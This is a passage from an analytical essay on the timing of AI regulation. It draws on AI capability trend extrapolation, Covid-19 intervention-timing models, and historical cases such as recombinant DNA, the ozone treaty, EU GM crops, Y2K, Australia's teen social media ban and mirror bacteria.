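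Astral Codex Ten therefore falls back on Lindy's law, a rule for guessing how long something will last when one knows nothing except its age. If a trend has lasted *a* years, the chance that it lasts at least *t* more is

*a* / (*a* + *t*)

The essay dates the current era of AI progress from 2019, so the era is seven years old. The chance that it ends within two more years is then 1 − 7/9, or 22%, and its median remaining life is seven years.

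The answer depends on the starting date. The essay says to count from the last time the trend changed shape, and METR's figures suggest that growth sped up around 2024. By that count, the current pace is about two years old and has a 50% chance of ending within two more years. Growth could then slow without stopping. *METR time horizons now 10x year* predicts that growth, now about tenfold a year, will slow in 2026 or 2027. It argues that developers can't keep rapidly increasing their spending on reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts, once it makes up a large share of their compute. Growth at the older rate of about threefold a year would still double the horizon every seven or eight months.

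Even a 50% chance that growth will slow is a weak reason to wait. At the nine-to-one ratio of harms used earlier, a rule should be in force once there is a 10% chance that the danger has arrived. Someone who argues for waiting only because growth will level off would have to be 90% sure that this will happen in time, and the fact that all exponentials end doesn't justify that much confidence.

People who extrapolate the trend also need evidence that it could lead to a dangerous level of capability. If growth has a 50% chance of continuing, the level it leads to must have at least a 20% chance of being dangerous to meet the 10% threshold. Time horizons and Lindy's law don't provide an estimate of that second chance. Naam's figures from real work give some reason to expect that the dangerous level, at least for automated research, is further up the benchmark curve than it appears.

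The best evidence about a slowdown would come from its possible causes, such as a shortage of chips, data or new ideas. METR looked for these at Anthropic and saw no significant obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months. According to Infobae, METR also said that its understanding of the obstacles had changed several times during the work and that it had no confidence in the conclusion. Anthropic redacted the analysis.

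## What epidemics show about acting a week early or late

Epidemiologists have estimated how an earlier response would have changed the Covid-19 epidemic. They fitted models to daily counts of cases and deaths, moved the response to an earlier date and ran the models again. Nobody can rerun the past few years of AI progress in this way to see what a law passed a year earlier would have done. The Covid-19 results are the best measurements available of the effects of delaying a response to exponential growth, though critics dispute how much of the response governments controlled.

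### A week in the United States

In *Differential Effects of Intervention Timing on COVID-19 Spread in the United States*, Pei, Kandula and Shaman (2020) modelled how the virus spread among all 3,142 US counties. They used census commuting records, and later data on visits to shops and restaurants, to estimate how people carried it from one county to another. The main unknowns were how fast the virus spread in each place and what share of infections was officially counted. The model gave each of the 311 counties with the most cases its own transmission rate, and the other counties shared 16 rates.

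For each day from 21 February to 3 May 2020, they ran the model forward and adjusted the unknowns to fit the cases reported 9 days later and the deaths reported 16 days later. Those were the average delays between a person becoming contagious and appearing in each count. This gave them a daily record of how transmission fell after 15 March, when control measures began across the country. They then modeled the same decline in transmission starting one or two weeks sooner.

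| Where | Shift | Deaths avoided by 3 May | Deaths without the shift, relative to deaths with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 week | 55% | 2.2 times |
| United States | 2 weeks | 83% | 5.8 times |
| New York area | 1 week | 80% | 5.1 times |
| New York area | 2 weeks | 94% | 16 times |

Nationwide, acting one week earlier would have saved an estimated 36,000 lives, with a 95% interval from 30,000 to 41,000. The New York figure is close to what the doubling formula gives for a three-day doubling time. The two-week estimate is close to the 90% that the Jewells calculated for almost the same dates. The estimates from Pei and colleagues come from their May 2020 preprint. They published a later version that December, and a Johns Hopkins summary gives slightly lower shares, with 54% of deaths avoided by acting one week earlier.

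The simulation stops on 3 May, so some of the deaths it counts as avoided might only have been delayed past that date. It also makes the early response longer as well as earlier, because when the shifted sequence runs out, the model holds transmission at its last estimated level for the remaining one or two weeks. It can therefore estimate the harm from acting late, but not whether a country that starts early would also have to stop early because people lose patience.

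In a second experiment, Pei and colleagues modeled what would happen if every county relaxed its measures on 4 May and each infected person then infected 1.5 others. In the model, confirmed cases kept falling for almost two weeks because people infected before the change were still being counted, so the daily figures would have made the relaxation look safe. Reimposing measures after three weeks instead of two led to about 23,000 more deaths by 1 July.

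### A week in England

The British government asked people to isolate and keep their distance on 16 March 2020 and ordered a lockdown on 23 March. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025), the lockdown should have come a week earlier. Modelling indicated that this would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England by 1 July. Tanner (2025) reports in *Government failures in early pandemic response cost 23,000 lives, inquiry finds* that this was 48% of first-wave deaths, so by that estimate the week's delay roughly doubled the number of deaths.

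Baroness Heather Hallett, chair of the UK's Covid Inquiry, summed up the response of the UK's four governments as "too little, too late". Social Care Today's *Covid Inquiry* (2025) reports that her inquiry called February 2020 "a lost month", when the prime minister, Boris Johnson, chaired none of the government's emergency meetings and official activity slowed over the school holiday.

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded that if the advisory restrictions had begun sooner, the lockdown might have been shorter or unnecessary. This finding may matter more for timing than the number of deaths. By the time ministers first considered a lockdown, they could no longer avoid one. In the general argument, early action is the more burdensome choice because the danger may never come. Here, the early restrictions would have been less burdensome than the lockdown that followed.

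GB News' *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved* traces the estimate to Neil Ferguson's team at Imperial College London, which compared a lockdown on 16 March with the actual one. In the same article, the Oxford academics Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson object that the Inquiry treated speculative modelling as settled history. A commentary in UnHerd (2025) accuses the Inquiry of ignoring peer-reviewed research on whether lockdowns reduced deaths.

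Models for other countries produce effects as large or larger. The review *Transmission dynamics model and the coronavirus disease 2019 epidemic* cites a German study in which moving social distancing by five days changed the total number of cases at least threefold. That agreement is weaker support than it looks, because these models share a basic structure in which cases grow exponentially until a measure starts and fall afterwards. With that structure, an earlier start has to prevent a large share of cases. It is uncertain how much of the fall the measure caused.

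### Why a short measure can start too early

A government that could keep strict measures going indefinitely would have little reason to wait, but some policymakers in 2020 worried that the public would stop complying after a while. *Optimal, near-optimal, and robust epidemic control* (Morris, Rossine and colleagues, 2020) calculates when to start a measure that can last only a fixed time, to keep the peak number of infectious people as low as possible. That peak determines whether hospitals overflow.

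The paper uses the simplest standard epidemic model, in which people are susceptible, then infectious, then recovered and immune. In its main example, each infectious person would infect three others in a population with no immunity, and people stay infectious for 14 days on average. Early on, infections double every 4.9 days. Without any measures, 30% of the population is infectious at the peak.

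Suppose a government stops all transmission for 28 days while almost nobody has caught the virus. The number of infectious people falls to about 14% of its starting level. But nearly everyone is still susceptible, so when the measure ends, growth resumes at the old rate and the number returns to its starting level in two weeks. The epidemic then reaches the same 30% peak, six weeks later than it would have without the measure.

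A later start lowers the peak because more people are already immune when the measure ends. If it starts too late, however, the peak has already happened. The best date makes the two peaks equal, one just as the measure begins and one after it ends. Solving the model's equations for a complete 28-day stop gives these peaks:

| Start of the measure | Share of people infectious at the peak |
|---|---|
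| 2 weeks early | 27% |
| 1 week early | 23% |
| Best date | 16% |
| 1 week late | 26% |
| 2 weeks late | 30% |

Starting a measure one week too early or too late loses at least half of the possible benefit. The best date falls while infections are still rising steeply, so a small error in timing greatly changes how many people are infectious when the measure begins. Morris and colleagues find that the best design holds the number of infectious people steady while immunity builds up and then stops transmission, rather than suppressing it completely throughout. But this design is just as sensitive to its starting date.

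Starting late is worse than starting early by the same amount, but in this example the gap is only three percentage points for a one-week error, and starting two weeks early is slightly worse than starting one week late. The better reason to err on the early side is that it leaves time to correct the mistake. The large peak comes after the early measure, when hospitals may have added beds and researchers know more about the disease, whereas a late measure begins after the worst has happened.

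In this model, a well-timed measure is followed by a second wave as high as the first, so it will also look like a failure. If no second wave comes, the government acted too late.

Whether an intervention is too early depends on its goal. Di Lauro, Kiss and Miller (2020) show in *Optimal timing of one-shot interventions for epidemic control* that reducing the total number of infections calls for a later start than reducing the peak. Delay can also be the goal. Atkeson and Kissler (2024) start from the premise that almost all Americans would have caught the virus by February 2024 whatever the government did, but that a first infection was far more dangerous before vaccination than after it. In that case, postponing someone's infection until after the vaccine arrived could save their life, even if it prevented no infections in the end. The six-week delay from the early measure can therefore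 still help if people use the time.

New Zealand and Taiwan avoided the choice by eliminating the virus locally and then containing cases that arrived from abroad. A place that can do this has no reason to let infections build up before acting.

For everywhere else, Morris and colleagues recommend adding a weak measure that people can keep up throughout. Cutting transmission by a quarter lengthens the early doubling time from 4.9 days to 7.8, so a week's error multiplies infections by 1.9 instead of 2.7. The weak measure adds little if the strong one starts at exactly the right time, but it helps when the timing is wrong, as it usually is. The model assumes complete information and a population that mixes evenly, and real governments have neither. *Effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 cases*, a British modelling study, adds that a single national date can be too early for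 some places and too late for others.

### What people did before the orders

The American and British estimates describe what would have happened if people had changed their behaviour sooner. It's less clear that an earlier order would have made them do so.

Goolsbee and Syverson (2020), in *Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion*, used phone location records to count customer visits to 2.25 million US businesses. Between the start of March and mid-April 2020, visits fell by about 60%, and much of the fall came before most stay-at-home orders. To isolate the effect of the orders, they compared businesses in the same commuting area but under different rules. For example, Moline and Rock Island in Illinois had an order, while Davenport and Bettendorf, just across the border in Iowa, did not. Businesses on both sides lost most of their customers, and the orders explained only about 7 of the 60 percentage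 points.

Fear of infection seems to explain much of the rest. Visits fell more where more people had died, and customers moved from busy shops to quieter ones. When governments lifted their orders, visits recovered by only about 5%.

The US figures don't isolate the harm done by late orders, because Pei and colleagues moved the entire fall in transmission to an earlier date, including the part that came from frightened people staying at home. If the orders had come a week earlier but the fear had not, the benefit would have been smaller, and nobody knows by how much. The British estimate may have the same weakness, since people were already being advised to keep their distance in the week before the lockdown.

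But the figure of 7 points measures visits to shops rather than infections, and it leaves out homes, schools and most workplaces. It also covers only stay-at-home orders, not every measure a government can take. The border comparison misses any effect an order has on both sides of the border. If the Illinois order alarmed people in Iowa, the method counts their reaction as voluntary. *Evaluating the impact of stay-at-home orders* looked at the dates of epidemic peaks instead. It found that the date of an order had only a modest effect on how long cases and deaths took to peak, but that the effect was much stronger in places that acted late.

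Voluntary caution also lags behind infections. Goolsbee and Syverson roughly calculated that the rise in local deaths would account for about half of the fall in visits. Deaths appeared in the count about 16 days after people became contagious, and infections grow tenfold in that time in the example from Morris and colleagues. People who wait for deaths nearby before staying home therefore respond very late. A government with better information could have warned them sooner, even if its legal orders added little.

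### The swine flu pandemic that never came

In early 1976, soldiers fell ill at Fort Dix, New Jersey. One left his sickbed for a forced march, collapsed and died. Harvey Fineberg, who later co-wrote the official review, told WNYC Studios that the Center for Disease Control (CDC) identified a swine flu virus of the type that caused the 1918–19 pandemic. According to Government Executive's *Flu's Fine Line* (2009), nobody had seen swine flu in humans since the 1920s.

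In March the CDC's director, David Sencer, sent his superiors a memo calling for a decision within two weeks. It described a strong possibility of a pandemic but gave no probability. President Gerald Ford announced a programme to vaccinate nearly the whole population. More than 40 million people received the vaccine, but the disease never reappeared (Neustadt and Fineberg, *The Swine Flu Affair*, 1978).

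The government suspended the programme in December, after doctors linked the vaccine to Guillain-Barré syndrome, which often paralyses people and sometimes kills them. Neustadt and Fineberg's chapter *Reflections* estimates about one death per two million people vaccinated, or some 20 in all.

The decision could have been right despite those deaths. Suppose there was a 2% chance of a pandemic that would kill one unvaccinated person in 1,000, and that the vaccine would prevent half of those deaths. Vaccination would then prevent one death per 100,000 people on average, 20 times as many as the side effect caused. But the government had a better alternative than doing nothing. It could have made the vaccine and stored it.

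Neustadt and Fineberg mainly criticise Sencer for combining two decisions that had different deadlines. Manufacturers needed an answer quickly because they had to prepare the virus strain and buy eggs to grow it in, but nobody needed to decide in March whether to vaccinate the country. Because Sencer tied the second decision to the first, everyone from him to Ford had only two weeks to consider mass vaccination, and they didn't examine the programme's weaknesses. His plan relied on many unstated assumptions, including that one dose would be enough, that stockpiling would be useless and that the manufacturers would need no new liability law, though Congress did have to pass one.

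Neustadt and Fineberg would have started production at once and made vaccination depend on a trigger everyone could understand, such as a second outbreak of a given size. They also wanted officials to say what evidence would make them change course, a question that an adviser named Alexander had put to Sencer. Without an answer, Ford had no grounds to reconsider during the summer. No further outbreak had come, but a pandemic was still possible.

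The officials had also refused to estimate how likely a pandemic was, because they considered such estimates unscientific. One participant described the reasoning of the CDC's advisory committee as a table with four boxes, one for each combination of pandemic or no pandemic and programme or no programme. Only a pandemic without a programme counted as avoidable harm, while a programme without a pandemic counted as good public health, so a false alarm seemed harmless. The CDC lost much of its credibility when the alarm proved false, and Neustadt and Fineberg expected people to accuse it of crying wolf the next time it proposed something new in preventive medicine.

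Their trigger also has a weakness. It relies on a claim by leading sceptics in the states that, with the vaccine in hand, they could have planned and carried out vaccination within two months of a new outbreak. If the flu had spread as fast as the virus in the Covid model, two months would have allowed about 12 doublings, enough to multiply infections several thousandfold. Vaccination would have gradually slowed the spread, but the early weeks would have been dangerous. A trigger based on severity would have come even later. They accepted that "somewhere in the world, some people have to die," because nobody could predict how deadly a flu virus would be before it spread.

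### How far the comparison with AI goes

The doubling time matters in the same way for AI. In the Covid model, a week is 1.4 doublings. A capability that doubles every four months takes almost six months to grow by the same factor, so in terms of growth, a six-month delay in AI policy is comparable to a week's delay in March 2020. This comparison doesn't measure how much harm the growth does.

The lesson about bundled decisions also applies to AI. A government can train inspectors and build tests while the evidence is still weak, and decide on restrictions separately. It would still have to check that it could impose the restrictions quickly enough, which Neustadt and Fineberg largely assumed in their own case.

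The Covid model's calculation of a best starting date doesn't apply to AI, because it depends on immunity. An epidemic subsides as it runs out of people to infect, and a measure that starts too early is wasted because it keeps immunity from building up. AI progress has no similar mechanism that makes the danger subside as it spreads. A pause in AI development can still come too early for other reasons, for instance if safety researchers learn little from weak models or if developers accumulate computing power during the pause. The Covid model can't be used to estimate how large those losses would be.

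Voluntary caution is also a weaker safeguard with AI than in an epidemic, because people who stayed at home in March 2020 mainly protected themselves, while an AI company that slows down mostly protects other people.

The largest difference between epidemics and AI is in measurement. Pei and colleagues could convert infections into deaths because they had a fatality rate for each age group, and they could check the results against two official counts updated daily. Even so, the official figures included fewer than one in ten infections from the end of March, because infections grew faster than testing. AI has no agreed unit of danger, and no equivalent of a fatality rate for converting a time horizon into expected harm. Without one, nobody can calculate how much harm a six-month delay in AI policy causes, even afterwards.

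## How earlier technologies were regulated before and after harm appeared

People have also had to regulate other technologies without being able to calculate the expected harm. In several cases, enough time has passed to see whether the rules came too early or too late, though these histories are rougher evidence than the Covid-19 models.

The six cases are recombinant DNA, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, genetically modified (GM) crops in the European Union, the year 2000 computer problem, children's use of social media, and mirror bacteria, which nobody has yet made. In the table, "binding action" means an enforceable rule, even if it covered only part of the activity.

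| Case | What people knew when they acted | From first warning to binding action | Room for revision | Later judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Plausible hazards, no known harm | 5 years (1971 to 1976) | Yes, but at first without a procedure | Prudent, though stricter than the danger required |
| Ozone-depleting chemicals | A theory in 1974, a measured ozone hole by 1985 | 4 years to a US aerosol ban (1978), 13 to a treaty (1987) | Yes, by design | A success, though the damage will take decades to heal |
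| GM crops in the EU | No confirmed harm to health from approved crops | Approval law in 1990, before any were on sale there; unofficial halt from 1998 | The halt had no legal text or review date | Costly, and an unlawful delay under trade rules |
| Year 2000 problem | The exact fault and its date | 27 years (1971 to 1998) | Little needed, since the work had a fixed end | Disputed |
| Social media and under-16s | Reports of harm, with a disputed cause | About 8 years (2017 to 2025) | Yes, by ordinary legislation | Too early to say; weak compliance at first |
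| Mirror bacteria | Extrapolation from known biology | 19 months (2024 to 2026), for US federal funding only | Yes, as government policy | Too early to say |

The intervals depend on what counts as the first warning. For example, the interval for recombinant DNA would be two years instead of five if it were measured from the scientists' public letter of 1974.

### Recombinant DNA

Recombinant DNA is genetic material made by joining DNA from different organisms. In June 1971 the microbiologist Robert Pollack called Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford who planned to join bacterial genes to those of SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. Pollack worried that the work could put tumour-virus genes into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Fredrickson, who directed the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) during the controversy that followed, tells the story in *Asilomar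 and Recombinant DNA* (1991).

On 26 July 1974, Berg and other leading scientists published a letter asking colleagues to halt two kinds of experiment. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, one kind gave bacteria a type of resistance gene that their species did not already have. The other joined genes from animal viruses to plasmids, the small rings of DNA that bacteria can pass to each other. Researchers stopped voluntarily. In February 1975, about 150 of them met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed to resume under rules. *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment* gives the two basic principles: researchers should build containment into the design of an experiment, and the strength of the containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. The NIH turned the agreement into detailed guidelines in July 1976.

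In his foreword to Fredrickson's memoir, LeRoy Walters, an ethicist who served on the NIH's advisory committee for recombinant DNA research, concedes that the work turned out to pose no unique dangers. He still thinks the caution was reasonable, because nobody in 1973 or 1975 had a firm basis for estimating the harm. He estimates that the episode delayed research by two or three years at most.

Hindsight is more reliable here than in most false alarms because the NIH gradually removed the protection. If the original rules had stayed in force, people could still argue that they had prevented a disaster. The NIH made a major revision in December 1978 and further changes about every three months after that. In January 1980, it lowered the containment requirements for many experiments with *E. coli* K-12, a laboratory strain that about 80% of all studies used, according to the US Congressional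 Research Service (1982). Laboratories went on to do similar experiments under the looser rules, and the feared disaster did not happen.

Walters mainly criticizes the 1976 guidelines for having no clear revision process. Proposals to loosen the rules could therefore look like attempts to break them. By early 1979 Maxine Singer, one of the first scientists to urge caution, was complaining that the rules were being relaxed too slowly. In the memoir's preface, Fredrickson writes that the rules limited experiments so severely that they made the risks harder to discover, a drawback that Gans's adoption model predicts.

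The NIH could enforce its guidelines without a statute because the federal government paid for most of the research. A scientist who ignored them could lose his grants, as Martin Cline of the University of California did after an unauthorised attempt to treat two patients with recombinant DNA in 1980. The guidelines did not bind private companies, and Congress debated bills to change this but passed none. Many firms still submitted their plans for review voluntarily.

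The scientists' early openness about the hazards also caused political trouble, including hearings, lawsuits and attempts at local bans. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, the city council got Harvard and MIT to suspend some of the work while a citizens' board studied it. The council then let the research resume under standards that Time's *DOOMSDAY* describes as only slightly stricter than the NIH's. Fredrickson estimated that recombinant DNA took up at least half of his time from 1976 to 1978.

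### Genetically modified crops in Europe

The EU also acted before anyone had shown harm, but its restriction was much harder to lift. A 1990 directive required official approval to release or sell a GM organism, and the EU approved several crops under it. But in March 1996, the British government announced that mad cow disease had probably infected people, which badly damaged public trust in food regulators. The first large shipments of American GM soya reached Europe later that year.

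From October 1998 the EU approved no new GM crops. In June 1999 five governments, including France and Denmark, declared they would block approvals until the EU had rules for labelling and tracing GM products. The EU adopted those rules in 2003 and resumed approvals in May 2004, when it allowed imports of an insect-resistant sweetcorn.

This halt is known as a de facto moratorium because no law imposed it, so it had no expiry date or scheduled review. The blocking governments had also tied its end to new legislation, so reassuring studies of the crops' safety could not end it. In 2006 a World Trade Organization panel ruled, in a case brought by the United States, Canada and Argentina, that the EU had caused "undue delay".

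The US government estimated that its maize growers lost about $300 million a year in exports. Some of the harm fell on poorer countries. Zambia refused GM maize as food aid during a severe food shortage in 2002, partly because it feared losing farm exports to Europe and doubted the maize was safe. The chemical company BASF moved its plant-biotechnology headquarters from Germany to the United States in 2012, citing a lack of acceptance in Europe. Two decades after the moratorium ended, EU farmers still grew only one GM crop commercially, a maize first approved in 1998.

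A European Commission review of more than 130 research projects concluded in 2010 that biotechnology was not in itself riskier than conventional plant breeding. That finding makes the halt look like a false alarm about health. But some opponents of the crops cared more about herbicide use, corporate control of seeds or the right to know what they were eating, and for them the labelling rules were a gain.

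Both the NIH and the EU imposed stricter rules than the danger turned out to require. The NIH's standing committee met in public to revise its rules as evidence arrived, and most of them had been lifted within about six years. To relax its rules, the EU needed agreement among governments whose voters disliked the product, and European shoppers lost little by going without it. The EU case resembles the two-period example in which the government can undo the harm but not the restriction, and restricting first is the worse choice.

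### Ozone-depleting chemicals

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in spray cans, refrigerators and foams, would drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine. They expected the chlorine to destroy ozone, the gas that shields life from much of the sun's ultraviolet light, but nobody had yet observed any such loss.

The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, and Canada, Norway and Sweden took similar steps at about the same time. Spray cans were easier to regulate because manufacturers could switch to pumps or other propellants, but other uses of CFCs continued. The Option Space, a newsletter on AI and geopolitics, says that industry lobbying held off regulation for ten years after the hypothesis that CFCs damage the ozone layer. This is fair for refrigerants but overlooks the aerosol bans.

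In May 1985 scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over their station at Halley Bay had fallen by about a third. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, 13 years after the first warning, in 1974, that CFCs could damage the ozone layer. It required industrial countries to halve their CFC consumption within about a decade, which would not have been enough to repair the ozone layer.

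The treaty worked because its members could tighten it, a design that The Option Space calls "start-and-strengthen". They agreed to review the controls against new scientific assessments at least every four years. For chemicals already on the treaty's list, a two-thirds majority could impose deeper cuts without a new ratification by each country, which made every later step faster. By 1992 the members had replaced the 50% cut with a complete phase-out in industrial countries, due by 1996. Global use of ozone-depleting substances has fallen 98% since 1990.

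Because the treaty could be revised, governments could also sign it before the science was complete. In August and September 1987, research flights over Antarctica collected the measurements that tied the ozone hole to chlorine, but scientists released the results only after the signing. A government that doubted the theory could accept a moderate cut, knowing that new evidence would affect the next one.

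Substitutes also mattered, though they were less ready than people often assume. According to The Option Space, the chemical company DuPont switched from opposing regulation to supporting it because it had already developed profitable alternatives to CFCs. But DuPont had cut back its research on alternatives around 1980, when new regulation looked unlikely, and returned to it in 1986, when regulation looked likely again. Regulators who wait for substitutes may therefore wait a long time, because companies have little reason to develop them until they expect a rule.

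The Protocol came late by the standard of the doubling arithmetic, although it is often called the most successful environmental treaty. CFCs stay in the air for 50 to 100 years, so a large ozone hole still opened over Antarctica decades after the treaty, and scientists expect recovery there only in the 2060s. As in Casella's epidemic model, harm that persists requires an earlier response. The delay was survivable partly because CFC use grew slowly by AI standards, doubling only about every seven years even in its fastest decades. At a four-month doubling time, a 13-year delay would allow 39 doublings.

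### The year 2000 problem

Programmers had long saved computer memory by storing years as two digits, so many systems would read 2000 as 1900. The computer scientist Bob Bemer published a warning in 1971. Few organisations did much until the mid-1990s, and President Clinton ordered US agencies to protect their critical systems only in February 1998.

Much of that wait was sensible. Memory was expensive in 1971, and most owners expected to replace their software long before 2000. Programmers who still wrote two-digit dates in the 1990s had less excuse. But the deadline was fixed, so anyone could count back from it to decide when repairs had to start. Responses to AI are hard to time mostly because there is no such date.

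Estimates of worldwide spending on fixing the Year 2000 computer bug usually start at about $300 billion. Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000, and people began to argue almost immediately about whether the spending had been necessary. Sceptics pointed out that Italy, Russia and South Korea had spent comparatively little and had few serious failures. The Australian economist John Quiggin later argued that most organisations could have repaired minor systems when they failed, but a US Senate committee concluded that the work had averted a crisis.

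The comparison with low-spending countries is weaker than it looks, because those countries relied less on old custom software and, by starting late, could use tools and corrected products that others had paid for. Some faults also did damage. A computer in Sheffield miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and gave more than 150 of them a wrong estimate of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome.

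An engineer could check whether a particular system would fail by running an unrepaired copy with its clock set to 2000. Few false alarms can be tested this directly. The results varied between systems, so Quiggin could be right about office equipment and still be wrong about banks or power stations.

### Social media and children

Governments restricted social media long after children had adopted it. A 1998 US law requires parental consent before websites collect data from children under 13, and platforms responded by setting 13 as their minimum age. But that law dealt with privacy and predates every large social network. In 2017, the psychologist Jean Twenge drew wide attention with an article linking smartphones to teenage depression. Other researchers disputed that the link was causal or large, and the dispute continued as more countries considered restrictions.

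Australia's parliament passed a minimum age of 16 for social media accounts in November 2024, about a week after the government introduced the bill. Platforms had a year to prepare before the rule took effect on 10 December 2025. The first results from a two-year study by eSafety, the country's online safety regulator, compare the period before the ban with March 2026. Anadolu's *Australia sees small drop in youth social media account ownership* (2026) reports that the share of under-16s with an account fell from 52.4% to 42.1%, while the share using social media with or without an account fell only from 85.9% to 81.5%.

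The number of account holders had fallen by a fifth, but the number of users had fallen by only one in 20. The Spokesman-Review's *Most Australian teens still on social media three months after under-16 ban* adds that about 58% still used the platforms at least daily, down from roughly 60%. Use of messaging and online games increased. Parents also became less aware of what their children were doing online, which could make it harder for children to get help.

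Australia's experience seems to fit the Collingridge dilemma, since the law tried to change a habit that 86% of children already had. But missing age checks may also explain the small effect. About half of the children who kept their accounts said that the platforms had never checked their age, and an early law with the same gap might have failed too. The regulator is investigating five platforms. According to Xinhua's *Social media use among Australian under-16s falling since ban implemented* (2026), the government plans to double the maximum fine to 99 million Australian dollars.

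Three months is also too short to judge the ban, which may do more for children who are now eight and have never had an account than for those who had to give one up. Andrew Leigh, an assistant minister, defended the ban in The Straits Times' *Australia defends teen social media ban after study shows most still online* by comparing it to minimum drinking ages, which nobody expects everyone to obey. More than 65% of the children surveyed said the ban had made no difference to their mental health, which is unsurprising because most of them were still online.

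### Mirror bacteria

Many of life's molecules come in left-handed and right-handed forms, and living things use almost entirely one form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Immune systems might not recognise it, and the viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not be able to attack it. In *Confronting risks of mirror life* (December 2024), Cai, Chang and colleagues warned of these dangers and recommended that nobody try to create such an organism unless new evidence showed that it would not be exceptionally dangerous. A 299-page technical report set out the evidence for their warning.

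Some of the people who warned against creating mirror cells had received a $3 million US grant in 2019 to build them, according to Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*. The biochemist Kate Adamala, who once worked towards that goal, now fears deaths and irreversible ecological damage, according to Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* says the group that gave the warning believes no researchers are now actively trying to create mirror bacteria.

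The warning about mirror life came unusually early. A month later, the Congressional Research Service (2025) noted that some scientists thought mirror life was more than ten years away and would take a lot of money to create. *Mirror Life*, from the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, also puts it at least a decade away and calls for "red lines" well before anyone can build the organism. A UNESCO bioethics committee has asked for a global moratorium.

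The first enforceable rule followed in July 2026. The U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) classes creating mirror organisms as dangerous research that federal money may not support. Researchers who fail to recognise and report such work can lose their funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years. Stopping the work at every US institution would require further legislation, according to the policy, which also leaves purely computational research mostly unrestricted. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that some scientists who favour tighter regulation fear the policy's vague wording will cause confusion.

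This method worked for recombinant DNA, but funding rules now reach a smaller share of research. According to Walters, industry spent slightly less on health research than the federal government in 1986 and much more by 1995. A privately funded laboratory could legally continue today. For this reason, signatories of a joint statement against creating mirror life argue in Think Global Health that scientists' self-restraint must become lasting policy. Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposes an international code of conduct and voluntary commitments as a step towards stronger government action.

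A ban on mirror organisms would sacrifice little, because nearly all the expected benefits come from mirror molecules. Etelcalcetide, a drug for some dialysis patients, consists almost entirely of mirror-image amino acids. But the techniques for making useful molecules are also steps towards a mirror bacterium, and scientists disagree about where to stop, according to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*. The article suggests increasing scrutiny as research gets closer to an organism that can reproduce, and adjusting the boundaries as the science changes.

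It also notes that nobody can confirm some of the dangers without creating the organism, so if the ban holds, critics will always be able to call the warning a false alarm. RAND's *Mirror Life* (2026) argues that watching a technology and managing the harm as it appears cannot work here, because knowledge of how to make the organism could spread as soon as someone succeeded. This argument is persuasive if the biology is right. The case depends on extrapolation, but the harm would be permanent and people give up little by waiting, so even a modest chance that the scientists are right justifies the ban.

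### Whether warning shots produced treaties

The aerosol bans came before the discovery of the ozone hole and the treaty came after it, so it is unclear how much a visible shock contributes to regulation. The Option Space compared several cases to see when a warning shot leads to an international agreement. It defines a warning shot broadly, as any event that makes an extreme future risk salient to policymakers and the public.

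In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Very little radiation escaped, but about 140,000 people left their homes, and the US tightened its safety rules. No treaty followed, and other governments treated the accident as a lesson, since it had harmed nobody outside the country. The accident also led the American nuclear industry to set up a body to inspect its members' plants, and that body later became the model for an international one.

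The Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986 and spread fallout across Europe. Within five months, countries had concluded two binding conventions, one on notifying others of an accident and one on assistance. The International Atomic Energy Agency already had the necessary experts and the Soviet Union as a member, so countries did not have to create a forum during the Cold War.

Pandemic warnings had weaker effects. The SARS outbreak of 2003 led governments to strengthen existing health regulations, and the Ebola outbreak of 2014 produced calls for better coordination but no new binding agreement. After Covid-19, countries took more than three years to negotiate a pandemic treaty. It has no direct enforcement authority, and the United States has not joined.

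The Option Space concludes from these cases that a shock is more likely to produce an agreement if five conditions already hold: a capable institution exists, the cause is clear, the harm crosses borders, political interests align, and a solution is available. It predicts that AI incidents will often not meet these conditions, because their causes can be hard to trace and no AI body has the nuclear agency's combination of expertise and diplomatic standing.

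Five conditions are a lot to draw from so few cases, and not every case fits. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol before scientists had proved what caused the ozone hole. After the 2011 Fukushima accident, countries agreed only on a non-binding plan, even though the atomic agency was already in place and the source of the radiation was obvious. The review presents its conclusions as a rough map, with overlapping conditions. Its most secure finding is that even a severe accident may not lead to a treaty, which matters to anyone who hopes an AI warning shot will persuade governments to act.

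After Chernobyl, governments quickly agreed on conventions, but these covered only the least demanding part of the problem, which was what countries should do after an accident. The conventions did not make the reactors any safer.

### Features of well-timed responses

A response counts as well timed here if it took effect before most of the serious harm, or if it imposed little burden when the harm never came. By that test, the response to recombinant DNA did well, the ozone treaty did fairly well, and the European crop moratorium did badly. The response to mirror bacteria looks promising so far. Three features recur in the better-timed responses, though each needs qualification.

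Having few actors helped most when somebody had power over them, as the NIH did over recombinant DNA researchers through its grants, or when they had little to gain from going ahead. About 150 scientists could represent much of recombinant DNA research at one conference, a small number of companies made most of the world's CFCs, and mirror bacteria may have no active developers at all. A few large platforms also dominate social media, but they have done a poor job of keeping children out. The year 2000 problem involved millions of owners, who acted in time because each would suffer if their own systems failed.

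People accept an early restriction more readily if a substitute, such as a different propellant or a mirror molecule, gives them most of the benefit. Substitutes also make a mistaken restriction easier to keep. European consumers could buy conventional food, so few of them had a reason to demand an end to the moratorium.

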